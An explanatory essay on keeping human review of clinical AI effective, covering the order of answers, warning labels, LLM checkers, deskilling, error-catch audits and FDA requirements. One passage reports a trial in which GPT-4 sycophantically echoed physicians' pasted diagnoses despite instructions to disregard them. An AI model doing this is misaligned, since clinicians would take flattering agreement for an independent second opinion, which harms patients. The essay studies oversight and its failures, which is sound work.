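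Many patients want a human clinician. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Some of them may change their minds as they get used to AI, and someone who has waited four months for an eye appointment may feel differently from someone with chest pain. A clinic could let patients choose, as long as it told them how accurate each option was and could offer a clinician without a four-month wait.

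## Ways to make review work and to test it

If clinicians keep reviewing AI output, hospitals and developers can try to make their review more effective by changing when they see the AI's answer, warning them about doubtful outputs, and helping them keep their skills. Hospitals and developers can also test the review by measuring how many errors clinicians catch.

### Answering before the AI does

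If a clinician records her own answer before she sees the AI's, the AI can't have shaped it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 American physicians an hour to complete up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on every diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

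Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, 82% when they saw the AI second and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

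Committing to an answer first did not improve decisions in this study. GPT-4 averaged 87% by itself, so physicians who relied on it were usually right to. But committing first is meant to help when the AI is wrong, and the researchers didn't plant errors to test that. An earlier experiment with manipulated AI results is discouraging, because radiologists who had already read a scan correctly still often changed their reading to match a wrong result.

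Committing to an answer first also leaves a record to compare with the final answer. Among the physicians who answered alone first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Nobody could count such changes in the other group because those physicians had given no earlier answer.

The order also affected the AI. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to agree with those answers even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% when the AI did. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. A physician could easily mistake such agreement for an independent second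 opinion. The obvious remedy is to withhold the physician's answer from the AI until it has finished its own analysis.

Having the physician answer before the AI also takes longer. Cases took an average of 723 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did, excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. At 20 cases a day, the extra 92 seconds per case would add about half an hour. A hospital could limit the extra time by requiring physicians to answer first only for high-risk decisions, or for a random tenth of cases.

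VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, an article on whether AI erodes doctors' skills, describes delaying the AI's suggestion instead of showing it by default, and making clinicians justify accepting it. The second idea makes sense where doctors already have to explain a dismissal. But it could push busy doctors to reject good advice, so a hospital that tried it would need to track the false override rate.

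### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

Doctors might review more effectively if they were warned which outputs to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested such warnings in a follow-up to their first trial of planted errors. They asked 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

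One group saw only the recommendations. The second group was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain would be about 15 points on each.

The result is promising because a warning light takes up almost none of a doctor's time. But the confidence interval includes a benefit too small to matter much, and we can't tell from the average whether doctors caught more errors or made better use of correct advice. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the colours together, so either might account for most of the effect. The trial took place at a single site in Lahore, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance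 on AI diagnostic suggestions*, a copy of its registration. Qazi and colleagues posted the study in June 2026 as a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed.

### Automated checkers

Each rating in that trial was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families. The trial therefore partly tested an automated checker, software that examines another system's output and flags what looks doubtful. Such checkers are attractive because a clinician could spend most of her limited time on the outputs they flag.

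The danger is that she will trust whatever the checker doesn't flag. Suppose that an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a clinician working without a checker catches half of them. With a checker, she catches 80% of the errors it flags but only 20% of those it doesn't:

| | No checker | Checker that flags 80% of errors | Checker that flags 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 0 | 40 | 20 |
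| Errors not flagged | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Errors the clinician catches | 25 | 34 | 22 |
| Errors that remain | 25 | 16 | 28 |

In this example, the checker has to flag at least half of the errors to do any good. Whether it can depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first system. Two LLMs from different companies may have learned from much the same textbooks and websites, and both may be working from the same incomplete patient record. Qazi and colleagues used models from different families, which should help. But they planted the errors, so the checking models had no particular reason to share them. The checking models might do worse on mistakes that LLMs make on their own.

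In its discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after a product goes on sale. Innolitics reports that any judge of a device's answers in testing, human or LLM, should be independent of both the company seeking authorisation and the company that built the model. This guards against a conflict of interest, but an LLM from an unrelated company can still miss the same errors the device misses.

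Innolitics has proposed using an LLM to judge a device's output, with engineers and radiologists auditing the LLM against acceptance rates above 95%. If the device was usually right, the LLM could come close to that target by approving everything, and Doctronic's agreement rate in Utah has the same weakness. A developer should instead report what share of the device's errors the LLM flags and how many correct outputs it also flags.

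### Keeping the skill to review

A checker doesn't help a clinician who can no longer judge the outputs it flags. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines every AI tool before its trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Banner's president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

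These measures are sensible, but nobody knows how well they work. VietNamNet reports that no clinical trial has shown any strategy to prevent deskilling.

Regular practice without AI is the most obvious safeguard against losing skill, but it may not be enough. In the Polish colonoscopy study, endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell even though they were still doing nearly half of their procedures without AI. The fall may have had other causes, but unaided work may not preserve a skill if doctors treat it as an interruption. Unaided practice could also harm patients, because if the software does find more cancers, a hospital that turns it off one day a week will miss some of them.

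Radiologists can avoid this problem by practising on stored scans with known diagnoses. They would find out immediately what they had missed, and the hospital could compare their results from year to year. Endoscopists could use recorded video to practise spotting growths, but not to practise steering the camera to find them.

A hospital might require trainees to complete a certain number of unaided readings before they can use the software. It could test this rule by randomly assigning some trainees to follow it, then giving all the trainees the same cases a year later. Some of the cases should include wrong AI output, because a trainee who reads well alone may still follow a bad suggestion.

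Hospitals also have to decide which skills are worth the effort of maintaining. Tanner quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health asking, "what are the skills that we need to retain?" For clinician review, doctors need the skills to recognise the software's errors. A radiologist might safely forget how to measure a nodule by hand if she could still see that a measurement was implausible, but she would still need to know what a nodule looks like.

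### Measuring how many errors clinicians catch

Two recent reviews, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, include override rates among the things to monitor. A hospital can easily count how often clinicians override its software, but the rate doesn't show whether they were right. Suppose software makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. One radiologist corrects 40 of the errors and wrongly changes 10 correct outputs, while another corrects 5 errors and wrongly changes 45 correct outputs. Both override 5% of outputs, but the first catches 80% of the errors and the second catches 10%.

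To tell correct overrides from mistaken ones, the hospital has to know which AI outputs were wrong. It could log every output and the clinician's final decision, then draw a random sample of cases. Specialists who had seen neither the output nor the decision would establish the right answer for each case, using biopsies or later scans where possible. The hospital could then calculate the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that clinicians overrode) and the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that they overrode).

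The audit sample has to include cases in which the clinician agreed with the software, because auditing only the overrides would leave out the errors she missed.

The main obstacle is the number of cases. Suppose that the true catch rate is about 50% and the hospital wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96 AI errors

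The number of outputs it has to audit depends on how often the software is wrong:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to audit for about 96 errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 960 |
| 5% | 1,920 |
| 1% | 9,600 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 |

At ten minutes each, auditing 1,920 outputs would take 320 hours of specialists' time. A hospital that stopped after finding 20 errors would have a margin of about 22 points, so a measured catch rate of 50% could mean anything from 28% to 72%. The false override rate is much easier to estimate, because nearly all the audited outputs are correct. With 1,824 of them, the hospital could measure a rate of 2% to within about 0.6 points. (These figures treat every case as independent. If a few clinicians handled most of them, the hospital would need more.)

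Planting errors is quicker. A hospital could put old scans with known diagnoses into its radiologists' worklists, with wrong marks on them. To supply the 96 errors in a year, twelve radiologists would each need to see only eight such scans. The best errors to plant are ones the product has made. The hospital should also add old scans with correct marks, or radiologists may learn to assume that the marks on every old scan are wrong.

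Radiologists should know that the hospital does this, and the planted scans must never reach a patient's record. If the system revealed each error right after the radiologist decided, she would also get feedback that daily work rarely provides. However, eight cases are far too few to judge an individual, and punishing radiologists for misses might lead them to override more correct outputs to be safe.

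It wouldn't be acceptable to plant errors in the care of real patients, such as a wrong insulin dose, to find out whether a doctor notices them. Hospitals would have to test that kind of review with simulated patients.

### What hospitals monitor now

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors in developing and testing the software, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing it after launch. The researchers who did the review published a six-point checklist covering a system from design to maintenance.

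Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding. A study may leave out later oversight because the researchers stopped writing at launch, or because nobody asked about it. Twelve studies is also a small sample. If one deployment in five had formal oversight, 12 chosen at random would still include none with it about 7% of the time. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of other reviews, concludes more carefully that oversight after launch exists but is incompletely specified, with little mature evidence from systems in routine use.

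Surveys also suggest that hospitals check software more carefully before launch than afterwards. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American health care leaders in mid-2026. Of the organisations that had bought AI tools, 92% had evaluated them, but "validation" ranged from checking that a tool fitted the workflow to tracking its accuracy over time. Eleven of the leaders said a lack of money, time or staff was an obstacle to their AI plans.

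In Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), 84% of respondents said their organisations didn't record overrides consistently. Among frequent users of AI, 59% spent at least 30 minutes a day supervising or correcting its output. These figures come from a press release by a market research company and an AI consultancy, so they deserve some caution. If the first figure is roughly right, most hospitals couldn't calculate even an override rate, let alone a catch rate.

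Hospitals have little guidance on how to monitor clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant publications, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it offered limited advice on what to measure. Clinicians also get little guidance. In a survey of 355 doctors and nurses reported in TechTarget's *Survey*, only 27% said their organisation had published a policy on generative AI. Of those who knew of such a policy, 35% were aware of any guidelines for checking the output for accuracy.

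### What regulators could require before a product goes on sale

A regulator could ask a manufacturer to measure the catch rate in a modified reader study. Suppose the manufacturer collects 100 real errors its product made on stored cases and recruits 20 clinicians similar to the intended users. Each clinician reads 200 cases, 20 of them with errors, in the time she would have at work, so four clinicians review each error. This 10% error rate is still higher than in most clinics, but much closer to practice than the rates in most experiments on automation bias.

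At three minutes per case, the readings would take 200 hours, or 400 if the clinicians also read every case without the software. Many manufacturers already pay for reader studies of about this size, so most of the extra cost would come from finding the errors. A product that is wrong in 2% of cases would have to process about 5,000 stored cases to produce 100 errors.

The FDA might not have to wait for new guidance. Covington points out that the agency has developed its AI policy through individual decisions before. It began accepting plans for future changes to AI devices as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised such plans and formal guidance explained the process. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the discussion paper's ideas for testing before sale appear to fit within existing processes, but those for monitoring afterwards may require new legal powers.

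Exempt decision support is harder to address, because the FDA can't demand a study of software that isn't a device. The agency could revise its guidance so that a successful test counted as evidence that the software meets Criterion 4. Developers would then have a reason to run the test, but only Congress could require it.

TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that one research team wants the FDA to require a registered prospective trial for every moderate- and high-risk AI device before clearance. The team also wants insurers to link payment to proven benefit. It found that only three of 1,357 AI devices had been evaluated on patient outcomes. Of the 34 trials it found, 32 were industry-led, and most focused on accuracy.

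Prospective trials would give the best evidence about clinicians and software working together. But the Swedish mammography trial took about five years to produce results on interval cancers. If every product had to wait that long, many would be out of date before they reached a hospital. Linking payment to benefit would let products go on sale while evidence accumulated, though small companies might struggle to survive without the income.

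### What regulators could require afterwards

A regulator could also ask manufacturers to repeat the catch rate test after a year or two, with clinicians who have been using the product. According to Lenz, the FDA's current quality rules require manufacturers to verify a device again when they change its design. Clinicians can lose skill or stop paying attention without any change to the design, so this rule would not require manufacturers to repeat the test.

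In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how people interact with them and what should trigger a reassessment (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

Manufacturers couldn't do this monitoring alone, because hospitals hold the records of what clinicians decided and what happened to the patients. A small hospital couldn't audit 1,920 outputs, but 20 hospitals could audit 96 each and pool the results. They could then tell whether review was generally working, but they might miss one hospital where it had failed.

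Companies would prefer to do more of the testing after sale. Innolitics argues that the cost of gathering evidence before sale can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything. The FDA's existing guidance lets it accept some uncertainty about effectiveness if the manufacturer collects more data later, but Lenz has found the agency reluctant to do so in practice.

Delaying a product to test how well clinicians review its output can also harm patients. Suppose a product would spare 100 patients a year from serious harm if clinicians reviewed its output as well as the manufacturer expects. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that they review it so badly that the product harms 200 patients a year on balance, and that without a test nobody would notice for three years. On average, a six-month test would prevent harm to 60 patients, but 45 would suffer harm during the delay that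 the product would have prevented. If the chance of failure were one in 20, the test would prevent harm to 30 patients, and about 48 would be harmed by the delay.

A regulator could therefore reasonably skip the test for a product whose errors do little harm, such as software that measures a nodule the radiologist has already found. Testing is most justified when a product's errors can do serious harm and the manufacturer relies on clinicians to catch them.
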